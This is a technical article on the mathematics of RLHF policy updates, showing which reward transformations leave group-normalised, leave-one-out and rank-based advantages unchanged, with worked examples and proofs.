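# Reward transformations that leave group-normalized, leave-one-out and rank-based advantages unchanged

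## From preference comparisons to policy updates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it partly to recent machine-learning research and partly to older work in economics, philosophy and optimal control. RLHF usually has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model is a network that gives a prompt and a response a single number, higher for the kind of response people tend to prefer. In the second stage, the language model, called the policy, writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

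Many current methods sample several responses to each prompt and convert their rewards into advantages, which set how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each response. This conversion discards information. Subtracting the group's average reward removes any constant that all the rewards share. Dividing by their spread also removes their scale, and keeping only their order removes the sizes of the gaps between them. Whether this loss matters depends on what the preference comparisons determined about the reward, because some features of a learned reward are arbitrary ones that no comparison tested.

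### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, turns this into

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \quad \text{where } \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z}) \text{ is the logistic function.}$$

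The log-odds of a preference therefore equal the difference between the two rewards. When the rewards are equal, judges pick each response half the time. When they differ by 1, judges pick the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, about 95%.

To turn a language model into a reward model, engineers usually add a small linear layer that reads the network's final internal state and outputs one number. They then show it pairs in which a judge chose response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, and minimise the Bradley–Terry loss,

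$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt. If the chosen response already scores 1 higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Training widens gaps that have the right sign and reverses gaps that have the wrong one, but it does not widen them forever when judges disagree. If 73 judges in 100 prefer the first of two responses, the average loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of about 1, and any larger gap makes the fit worse.

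The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any function of the prompt, $C(x)$, to the reward therefore leaves the Bradley–Terry model unchanged. A reward model might score every answer to a cookery question around 40 and every answer to a tax question around −3, and comparisons between answers to the same question would not correct the gap.

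### From a group of rewards to an update

The second stage repeats one cycle many times. The training program draws a batch of prompts, has the policy generate $G$ responses to each, and passes each response with its prompt to the reward model. The $G$ responses to one prompt form a response group. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The examples from here on use a group of four responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 5, which is enough to show all the arithmetic.

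The aim is to raise the policy's expected reward. Responses are discrete pieces of text, so nobody can differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. But the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ of a response is differentiable, and since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the expected reward becomes an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

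The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward is its weight. As Lambert explains, a positive weight moves the parameters in that direction and a negative weight moves them the opposite way.

Used raw, the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 5 would make poor weights. None is negative, so the update would push up three of the four responses, including one that is worse than average, and the bad ones would lose ground only because probabilities have to sum to one. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number that depends on the prompt and not on the response being weighted. This leaves the expected gradient alone, since the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero, but it can make the estimate from a handful of samples much less noisy. With $A_i$ for the advantage of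 response $i$, the estimate for one prompt is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, gives the same expression with a minus sign because it writes the update as descent on a loss. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in it receives the same advantage.

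### Three sets of advantages for the same rewards

The leave-one-out advantage is a response's reward minus the mean reward of the other responses in the group. *Back to Basics* (2024) applies it to language models and credits it to Kool and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019. For the response with reward 5, the others average 1, so its advantage is 4. For the response with reward 0, the others average 8/3, so its advantage is −2.67. Leaving a response out of its own baseline makes the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate is exactly unbiased.

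GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, instead uses a z-score, which is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) defines that standard deviation with a divisor of $G$ (the population form) and sets all advantages to zero when every reward in the group is the same. In the running group, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3.5}\approx 1.87$.

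A rank advantage depends only on the order of the rewards. In a group of four, the simplest version ranks the responses from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best and subtracts the average rank, 2.5, to give a centred rank. GOPO, by Choi and colleagues, spaces the advantages evenly from −2 for the worst response to 2 for the best. For four responses, these advantages are the centred ranks multiplied by 4/3.

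| Response | Reward | Leave-one-out | z-score | Centred rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 0 | −2.67 | −1.07 | −1.5 |
| b | 1 | −1.33 | −0.53 | −0.5 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| d | 5 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 1.5 |

For response c, the columns differ in direction and not just size. Its reward equals the group mean, so its leave-one-out and z-scored advantages are both zero, and c adds nothing to the gradient under either. But c is also the second best of four, so a rank advantage makes it more likely. The leave-one-out and z-score columns are proportional to each other, so within a single group the choice between them only changes the length of the step. The choice matters when a batch mixes prompts whose rewards have different spreads.

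*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves some of its results for a tabular policy, in which every response to a prompt has its own trainable logit and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A gradient step that raises the log-probability of response $i$ adds to that response's logit and subtracts from every logit in proportion to the corresponding response's probability. When these changes are weighted by the advantages and summed over the group, the subtracted terms cancel if the advantages add up to zero, as they do in all three columns. One step of size $\eta$ on four different responses therefore changes the logit of each sampled response $i$ by $\eta A_i/4$ and leaves the unsampled responses' logits unchanged.

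So with leave-one-out advantages, the log-odds of d against c grow by $\eta$, and those of c against b grow by only $\eta/3$. With centred ranks, both grow by $\eta/4$. A real network shares its parameters across all responses, so an update to one response also affects others, but the advantages play the same role.

### Two reward models that fit equally well

Two reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well may still produce different policies when used for training. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then the default optimiser in RLHF. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a quantity $\delta(x)$ that depends on the prompt, and show that PPO can make different updates from equivalent rewards.

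PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the value network, which is trained to predict the reward. If it predicts 2 for the running example's prompt, the advantages in the simplest case are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Adding 10 to every reward for that prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, but until the value network has adjusted, the advantages are 8, 9, 10 and 13, and the update pushes up all four responses, including the worst. For the plain policy gradient, the offset adds noise but not bias, because a constant offset averages out over enough samples. Four samples are too few for this, so training runs with and without the offset drift apart.

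Wu and colleagues conclude that an ideal algorithm would filter out the offset $\delta(x)$ completely. That seems hard to dispute, because the offset is arbitrary. Leave-one-out, z-scored and rank advantages all remove it.

"Fit equally well" also has a looser meaning, on which people disagree. Engineers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order. A second reward model might give the running group 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 5. Both models contain the same ordinal information (which responses are better), so they have the same accuracy on these responses, but they differ in cardinal information (how much better). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model predicts that judges will prefer d to c about 95% of the time, and the second predicts 73%. Their losses would therefore differ with enough judges, even though their accuracy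 is the same. Only the rank advantages are sure to be the same for any two models that agree on the order.

Choi and colleagues think it is good to discard the gaps between rewards for tasks such as summarising and open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer. They argue that a reward model trained on comparisons learns which response is better far more reliably than it learns by how much, and that the size of a gap is often noisy or badly calibrated. If they are right, an advantage of 4 for response d relies on a gap whose size is unreliable.

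Discarding the gaps between rewards matters, though, because their size affects how strongly training favours one response over another. Wang and colleagues give an example with two good responses, one that judges prefer to a reference answer 99% of the time and one that they prefer 99.9% of the time. Training maximises reward minus a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. With a penalty weight of 1, the raw Bradley–Terry reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about ten. After a log-sigmoid transformation centred on the reference answer, the factor is 1.01. The transformation is strictly increasing, so both rewards rank every response identically. Wang and colleagues prefer the transformed reward because, they argue, a person would see little difference between the two responses and a learned reward probably cannot tell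 them apart reliably. This choice concerns only the size of the gaps, so it would make no difference to an estimator that keeps only the order.

Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still make training slow, if it gives the policy's likely responses almost the same reward and so leaves the training objective nearly flat. They prove a lower bound on the time that exact gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, and this bound scales as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. Shrinking every gap between rewards a thousandfold cuts the variance a millionfold and raises the bound a hundredfold, without changing accuracy. Rescaling easily undoes uniform shrinkage, and the researchers normalise rewards in their own experiments. Gaps that are small only among the responses a particular policy tends to produce are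 harder to correct with a single scaling factor.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write $A(r)$ for the list of advantages that an estimator computes from the rewards $r = (r_1,\dots,r_G)$ of a response group, and $T$ for a transformation of those rewards. The estimator is invariant to $T$ if

$$A(T(r)) = A(r)$$

for every possible group of rewards. It is equivariant if $A(T(r)) = k\,A(r)$, where the factor $k$ is known from the transformation alone: doubling every reward might double every advantage, for instance. The set of all transformations to which an estimator is invariant is its invariance class. Wu and colleagues use the word invariance more strictly, for a whole algorithm that makes identical updates from equivalent rewards on the same prompts and responses. Invariant advantages are not quite enough for that, because other parts of the update, such as a KL penalty, may depend on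 the size of the reward or of the advantages.

It also matters whether a transformation is the same for all prompts or differs between them. Adding 10 to every reward in a batch is a shared shift, while adding 10 only to the rewards for one prompt is a per-prompt shift. The Bradley–Terry loss is unchanged even by per-prompt shifts, because judges compare only responses to the same prompt.

A baseline that averages over the whole batch cancels a constant added to every reward, but not one that differs between prompts. If the running group shares a batch with a second prompt whose four rewards are 4, 4, 6 and 6, the batch mean is 3.5 and response d has an advantage of 1.5. Adding 10 to all eight rewards leaves every advantage unchanged. Adding 10 to only the second prompt's rewards raises the batch mean to 8.5 and lowers d's advantage to −3.5. The update then makes the best response to the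 first prompt less likely because of an arbitrary constant in the second prompt's scores.

If an estimator is scale-equivariant, doubling all the rewards doubles every prompt's gradient, which under plain gradient ascent is the same as doubling the learning rate. Doubling only the rewards for coding prompts gives those prompts twice as much weight relative to the rest of the batch, which no single change to the learning rate can undo.

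## Mean-centred and leave-one-out advantages ignore only shifts

The mean-centred advantage is a response's reward minus the mean reward of the whole group, including the response itself. In the running group, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 5, the mean-centred advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives the leave-one-out advantages. Something similar happens in every group. If $\bar r$ is the mean of all $G$ rewards, the rewards of the other responses add up to $G\bar r - r_i$, so

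$$r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this identity to relate leave-one-out advantages to Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant of GRPO that uses mean-centred advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) concludes from it that a program can subtract one shared mean from all the rewards and still get the unbiased leave-one-out gradient if it divides the sum by $G-1$ instead of $G$. With division by $G$, the mean-centred estimate points in the right direction on average but is too short, by a quarter in groups of four and by half in groups of two, because each response's own reward is part of its baseline.

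*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) treats the factor as harmless because changing the learning rate can compensate for it. This is true if every prompt has the same number of responses. If a group of 2 shares a batch with a group of 16, mean-centring reduces the expected gradient by half for the first prompt and by a sixteenth for the second. In both cases, the factor depends on $G$ and not on the rewards, so the same reward transformations leave both estimators unchanged.

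### Why only shifts cancel

Adding $c$ to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean also rises by $c$ and $(r_i + c) - (\bar r + c) = r_i - \bar r$. Each group has its own mean, so $c$ can differ from prompt to prompt. It can also depend on the rewards. For example, subtracting a group's lowest reward from every reward in that group leaves the advantages unchanged.

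For the converse, take the difference between two mean-centred advantages. The mean cancels, which leaves

$$A_i - A_j = r_i - r_j.$$

The advantages therefore preserve every gap between rewards in the group. If replacing each reward $r$ by $f(r)$ leaves the advantages unchanged in every possible group, then $f(a) - f(b) = a - b$ for any two reward values $a$ and $b$, because the gap between their advantages is unchanged in a group that contains both. Setting $b = 0$ gives $f(a) = a + f(0)$, which is a shift by the constant $f(0)$. The argument does not assume that $f$ is continuous or increasing. It also covers changes that vary between responses, such as a bonus for brevity, which leaves the advantages unchanged only if every response in the group earns the same bonus.

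The words "every possible group" are needed because capping rewards at 5 doesn't change the rewards of the group in the running example, but it would change the advantages of a group with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 7.

Replacing each reward $r$ by $3r + 10$ turns the running group into 10, 13, 16 and 25, whose leave-one-out advantages are −8, −4, 0 and 12. The 10 cancels, but the 3 multiplies every advantage, so the estimator is equivariant to scale. The argument about gaps also shows that positive affine maps are the only functions that multiply the advantages by a fixed positive factor in every group.

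Other increasing transforms change the proportions between the advantages. Lowering the reward of response d from 5 to 3 keeps the order, but the leave-one-out advantages become −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. Although the reward of response c is still 2, the update now makes c more likely, whereas before c contributed nothing to the gradient.

### A policy gradient built from reward differences

The case for ignoring shifts in language-model training goes back to Wu and colleagues, who introduced the algorithm P3O (Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization). They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an offset $\delta(x)$, which is the per-prompt shift that mean-centred advantages ignore. They state in their first lemma that such an offset changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the loss under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses.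 They conclude that one should not compare rewards across prompts, since a suitable $\delta$ can reverse the sign of any such comparison.

Training on pairs does not directly push the scores towards any particular offset. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves that, for any loss that depends only on the gap between two scores, the gradients with respect to the scores sum to zero for each prompt. For example, if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry loss has a gradient of −0.27 with respect to the chosen score and +0.27 with respect to the rejected score. The prompt's average score can still drift, because all the scores depend on the same network parameters.

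A reward model's per-prompt offsets can still carry some information about which prompts have good responses. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to pick the top-scoring 30% of responses from a pool that spanned many prompts, and checked the picks against human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. It then subtracted from each score the model's average score on separately generated responses to the same prompt. This kept the order within every prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest fall for a model trained on pairwise preferences. The information in the offsets is useful for filtering a dataset, but it cannot help a policy choose between responses to the same prompt.

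Wu and colleagues derive a form of the policy gradient in which the offset cancels before any sampling takes place. For a single prompt, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is $\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\nabla\pi(y)$. As a baseline, they subtract the policy's expected reward, $\sum_{y'}\pi(y')r(y')$, which leaves the gradient unchanged. Since $r(y)$ equals $\sum_{y'}\pi(y')r(y)$, both terms become averages over a second response $y'$:

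$$\nabla J = \sum_{y,y'}\pi(y')\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\nabla\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Swapping the names of $y$ and $y'$ gives an equally valid expression, and averaging the two gives

$$\nabla J = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))\,(\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y'))\big].$$

P3O estimates this from two responses per prompt. The responses come from a slightly older copy of the policy, so the algorithm corrects each term by the ratio of new to old probabilities. It also clips the update, as PPO does, to discourage large moves away from the old policy. One version clips the two responses separately, and the other clips the log of their probability ratio. Both versions use only the difference between the two responses' rewards.

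With two responses, the leave-one-out advantages are $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_1$. Without the ratios and the clipping, P3O's estimate is therefore the leave-one-out estimate for a group of two. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that the leave-one-out gradient for a group of any size is the average of the two-response estimate over all pairs in the group. In the running group, response d beats the others by 5, 4 and 3. Half the sum of these gaps is 6, and dividing by the six pairs gives d a weight of 1 in the gradient. Dividing d's leave-one-out advantage of 4 by the group size of 4 gives the same weight.

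Wu and colleagues' main theorem says that P3O and DPO are invariant to equivalent rewards and that PPO is not, if it starts from the same value network. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate policy-gradient stage. As Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) explain in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, it treats

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

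as the reward of a response and fits this implicit reward with the Bradley–Terry loss. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty.

DPO works partly because comparisons between responses to the same prompt ignore per-prompt shifts. The best policy for a reward $r$ under a KL penalty is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$, so the implicit reward of that policy is $r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses, but DPO does not need it, because $-\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels in each comparison. The theorem concerns an online version of DPO, in which the reward model labels pairs of fresh responses and prefers the first with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. A per-prompt shift does not change that probability, so it does not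 change the training.

### The value network in PPO

A reward offset changes PPO's advantages until the value network has adjusted to it. For a single-token response, two equivalent rewards give the same advantage only if their value networks' predictions also differ by $\delta(x)$. At the start of training, both runs use the same network, so their advantages differ.

In longer responses, the effect of a reward offset spreads over the tokens. PPO usually computes token-level advantages by Generalized Advantage Estimation, which sums the value network's one-step prediction errors, weighting an error $k$ tokens later by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. The engineer sets the discount $\gamma$ and the decay $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The reward arrives only at the last token, so an offset $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to that token's advantage and $(\gamma\lambda)^k\delta$ to the advantage $k$ tokens earlier. With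 $\gamma = 1$ and an offset of 10, setting $\lambda = 0.95$ adds about 6 to the advantage ten tokens before the last and about 0.06 a hundred tokens before it, while setting $\lambda = 1$ adds the full 10 to every token's advantage.

The theorem describes the start of training, though. As training continues, the value network learns to predict the expected reward, which shifts by $\delta(x)$ when the reward does. If the network predicted this exactly under both rewards, the advantages would again be equal. Group averages also estimate the expected reward. Zhou and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the leave-one-out gradient equals that of a gradient with the true expected reward as baseline, plus a term that shrinks as $1/G^2$.

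The network learns some kinds of offset faster than others. A constant shared by all prompts requires little more than a change to the network's output bias. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trained agents on long tasks with sparse rewards, found that a well-chosen initial bias could be sufficient, but still recommends a warm-up phase for the value network in case that bias is wrong. An offset that varies between prompts is harder to learn because the network has to predict it from the prompt. If each update removed a tenth of the remaining error, the error from an offset of 10 would fall below 0.1 after 44 updates. But a training run may use a given prompt only once or twice, in which case the error shrinks only as far as the network can generalise from other prompts.

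Several groups now train the value network before the policy, for reasons that go beyond offsets:

- *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that starting the value network from a reward model gives early tokens advantages that are too high, because the reward model has learned to score only complete responses. Its remedy is to train the value network to convergence while the policy stays fixed.
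- *T1* (2026) trained the value network for one pass over a task set before any policy step. A later run reused those weights and needed only two rollouts to recalibrate them.
- *Le Critique* (2026) used just 20 warm-up steps, and its value networks could still outperform a group-mean baseline when they had useful extra information. It expects longer warm-ups to help.

Even a trained value network can have persistent, systematic errors. *Start Classifying* (2026) estimated true values on mathematics problems by sampling 256 continuations from each point, and found that networks trained with squared error overestimated values where success was unlikely and underestimated them where it was likely. If a network similarly pulls its estimates of per-prompt offsets towards the middle, part of each offset stays in the advantages while the error lasts.

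The offset therefore affects PPO mostly at the start of training, and a warm-up can largely remove this effect. After that, PPO is affected only by the part of $\delta(x)$ that the value network fails to predict. The offset doesn't affect leave-one-out advantages, because they estimate the baseline afresh from rewards that contain the same offset. Wu and colleagues report better results for P3O than for PPO, but invariance may not be the reason, since P3O also has no value network to train and no token-level advantages.

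### The wider catalogue of ignored changes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend this kind of analysis to sequential decision problems. For each object computed from a reward function, such as a set of comparisons, an advantage function or an optimal policy, they work out which changes to the reward leave the object the same. If the object is a source of data about the reward, the data determine the reward only up to those changes. If the object is what the reward will be used to compute, errors in the reward that amount to such changes do not affect the result. A data source is therefore good enough for a use if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the result of that use the same.

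In a multi-step problem, potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with zero for terminal states, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. When the prompt $x$ is the starting state and the whole response is a single step that ends the episode, the added term is $-\Phi(x)$, which is a per-prompt shift.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the advantage function of a fixed policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one further change, which they call S′-redistribution. That change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward. A complete response has only one outcome, so redistribution has nothing to move. Their results then reduce to the following:

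| Object computed from the reward | Changes it ignores in general | Changes it ignores for single-step responses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return of each action | S′-redistribution | None |
| Advantage function | S′-redistribution, potential shaping | Per-prompt shifts |
| Softmax policy at a fixed temperature | S′-redistribution, potential shaping | Per-prompt shifts |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same best responses |

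Far more reward transformations preserve optimal policies than preserve these advantages. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This rescaling does change a softmax policy at a fixed temperature, because larger gaps between rewards make it favour the better responses more strongly.

In *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) study the shaping transformations as a mathematical group, in which applying one after another is the same as adding their potentials. Each transformation shifts the value function but doesn't change the advantages. If the potential is the policy's value function, the transformed reward is the advantage function. Mean-centring is the sampled, single-step version of this last transformation, with the group's average reward in place of the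 true value.

The catalogue's entry for comparisons needs adjusting for language models. Skalse and colleagues consider judges who compare, with logistic noise, complete trajectories that may begin in different states. Such comparisons determine the reward up to shaping with the same potential at every starting state, which for single-step responses is one constant shared by all prompts. In RLHF, judges compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. These constants also leave the advantage function unchanged.

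## Standardised advantages also ignore the scale of the reward

Tripling the rewards for one prompt triples its mean-centred advantages, and with them the prompt's weight in the update. GRPO's z-scored advantage, $A_i = (r_i-\bar r)/s$, removes this dependence by dividing by the group's standard deviation $s$. Vojnovic and Yun also write it purely in terms of reward differences:

$$A_i = \frac{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_i-r_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_{j,k}(r_j-r_k)^2}}.$$

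If every reward $r$ in the group becomes $ar+b$, with $a>0$, then $A_i$ stays the same, because $b$ cancels in each difference and $a$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. A negative $a$ would change the sign of only the numerator, which would reverse the sign of every advantage.

As with shifts, $a$ and $b$ can differ from prompt to prompt and can depend on the rewards. For example, rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before computing z-scores doesn't change the z-scores.

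The map $3r+10$, which tripled the running group's leave-one-out advantages, also triples the standard deviation of the group's rewards, from 1.87 to 5.61. Dividing the new deviations −6, −3, 0 and 9 by 5.61 gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, exactly as before. In a similar check, *SetGRPO* (2026) applied four positive affine maps to stored groups of real responses and found no systematic change in the training coefficients that it computes from standardised rewards.

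### Only positive affine maps cancel

For the converse, note that z-scoring discards just two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation. Anyone who has those two numbers can recover the rewards from $r_i = \bar r + sA_i$. Now take a second list of rewards for the same responses, with mean $\bar r'$ and standard deviation $s'$, and suppose that it has the same z-scores and that they are not all zero. Then

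$$r'_i = \bar r' + s'A_i = \frac{s'}{s}\,r_i + \Big(\bar r' - \frac{s'}{s}\,\bar r\Big),$$

which is a positive affine map of the first list. This holds for any change to the rewards of one group, including changes that treat some responses differently from others.

Usually, though, an engineer applies one fixed function $f$ to every reward in every group. On each group, $f$ has to act as a positive affine map, but the scale and shift of that map might still vary from group to group. In groups of three or more they cannot. The z-scores fix the ratio between any two reward gaps, because the standard deviation cancels when one gap is divided by another. In a group that contains the rewards 0, 1 and some other number $t$, this means

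$$\frac{f(t)-f(0)}{f(1)-f(0)} = \frac{t-0}{1-0} = t.$$

If the group has more than three members, the others can repeat these values. Rearranging gives $f(t) = f(0) + \big(f(1)-f(0)\big)\,t$ for every $t$, so $f$ is affine. Its slope is positive because the response with reward 1 must keep a higher advantage than the one with reward 0. As with shifts, we do not need to assume that $f$ is continuous or increasing.

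A square root, for example, keeps the order of the running group but turns its rewards into 0, 1, 1.41 and 2.24. The gap between c and d shrinks from three times the gap between b and c to twice that gap. The z-scores become −1.44, −0.20, 0.31 and 1.33, so response c has a positive advantage instead of zero.

### Two responses, or two reward values

The argument about ratios needs three different rewards in a group. With only two responses there is a single gap and nothing to compare it with. Both rewards lie half the gap away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the z-scores are

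$$A_1 = \operatorname{sign}(r_1-r_2), \qquad A_2 = -A_1.$$

In a group of two, the better response gets a z-score of 1 and the worse one gets −1, however far apart their rewards are. Every increasing transform preserves ties and the sign of the difference, so it leaves these z-scores unchanged.

This can remove parts of a reward that an engineer added on purpose. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, study rewards that multiply a response's quality by a factor that grows with its distance from the other responses. In a group of two, both responses have the same distance $d$, and the mean-centred advantage of the first is

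$$\tfrac12\,(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the qualities and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the diversity factor. Even here, the distance only changes how strongly the update favours the better response. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that influence too and leaves the sign of $q_1-q_2$.

The class also widens when rewards take only two values, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A straight line passes through any two points, so any increasing function acts on these two values as a positive affine map. For example, the map $101r-1$ replaces 0 and 1 with −1 and 100. Every increasing transform of a right-or-wrong reward therefore leaves the z-scores unchanged, at any group size.

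The same changes also leave rank advantages unchanged. If one response in a group of four is right, its z-score is 1.73 and each wrong response gets −0.58. If tied responses share their average rank, the centred ranks are 1.5 and −0.5. Both estimators weight the right response three times as heavily as each wrong one.

*Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) applies this to a bonus for consistent answers. It proves that z-scoring cancels the bonus if the rest of the reward is a binary correctness score plus a format score that is the same for the whole group, because the bonus then only widens the gap between right and wrong answers. The proof doesn't apply if the task gives partial credit or the format score varies between responses, because the group can then contain three or more reward values.

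### From winning a comparison to expected reward

Group size also affects the objective that z-scored training optimizes. Vojnovic and Yun derive the reward part of GRPO's objective, without clipping, for the smallest and largest groups.

In groups of two, the expected advantage of a response is the probability that its reward is higher than that of a response from the old policy (the one that generated the group), minus the probability that it is lower. Without ties, this equals twice the probability that it is higher, minus 1. Training therefore maximises how often the policy outscores the old policy. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which learns from preferences between pairs of responses, has the same reward term up to constants.

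If the reward model gives each response a fixed score, however, the implied preference is all or nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.04 gives a 51% preference for the higher-scoring response and a gap of 3 gives a 95% preference, but z-scoring the rewards in a group of two gives advantages of 1 and −1 in both cases.

In very large groups, the sample mean and standard deviation approach their true values under the old policy. The objective for a prompt $x$ then approaches

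$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[r(x,y)]}{\sigma_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\sigma_{\text{old}}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the old policy's responses earn. Both the subtracted term and the divisor are fixed during the update, so for a single prompt the aim is again to raise the expected reward. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains language models on conversations of several turns, gives a rate for this limit. After multiplication by the true standard deviation, the expected GRPO gradient differs from the ordinary policy gradient by a term that shrinks as $1/G$.

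The two objectives can favour different behaviour. Suppose a policy can answer in a risky style, which scores 10 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise, or in a safe style, which always scores 1. The risky style has the higher expected reward, 3 against 1, so training with very large groups makes it more common. But it scores lower than the safe style 70% of the time, so training with groups of two makes it rarer. Replacing the score of 10 with 1,000 would make no difference in groups of two.

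Vojnovic and Yun also work out where training would settle when a question has two possible answers and GRPO's penalty holds the policy near a reference policy. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.04, which they cite as the default in a widely used library, and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, by their formulas the probability of the better answer is 98% for groups of two and 99.96% for very large groups, however small the gap between the two rewards. With the same penalty but no division by the standard deviation, a reward gap of 0.01 would raise the probability in very large groups only from 50% to 56%. They explain the difference in large groups by an effective penalty weight of $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the policy's rewards, so the penalty weakens as the gap between rewards shrinks.

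### Tiny differences become full-sized advantages

If an estimator ignores scale, the size of a small difference in reward cannot limit its effect on the update. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, give an example with agents that answer questions about very large photos by zooming in. All 12 responses in a group are correct, but one of them zooms once more than the others, and its reward is lower by a small cost $\epsilon$. That response is $11\epsilon/12$ below the group mean, and each of the others is $\epsilon/12$ above it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{11}\,\epsilon/12$, so the advantages are

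$$-\sqrt{11}\approx -3.32 \quad\text{and}\quad 1/\sqrt{11}\approx 0.30.$$

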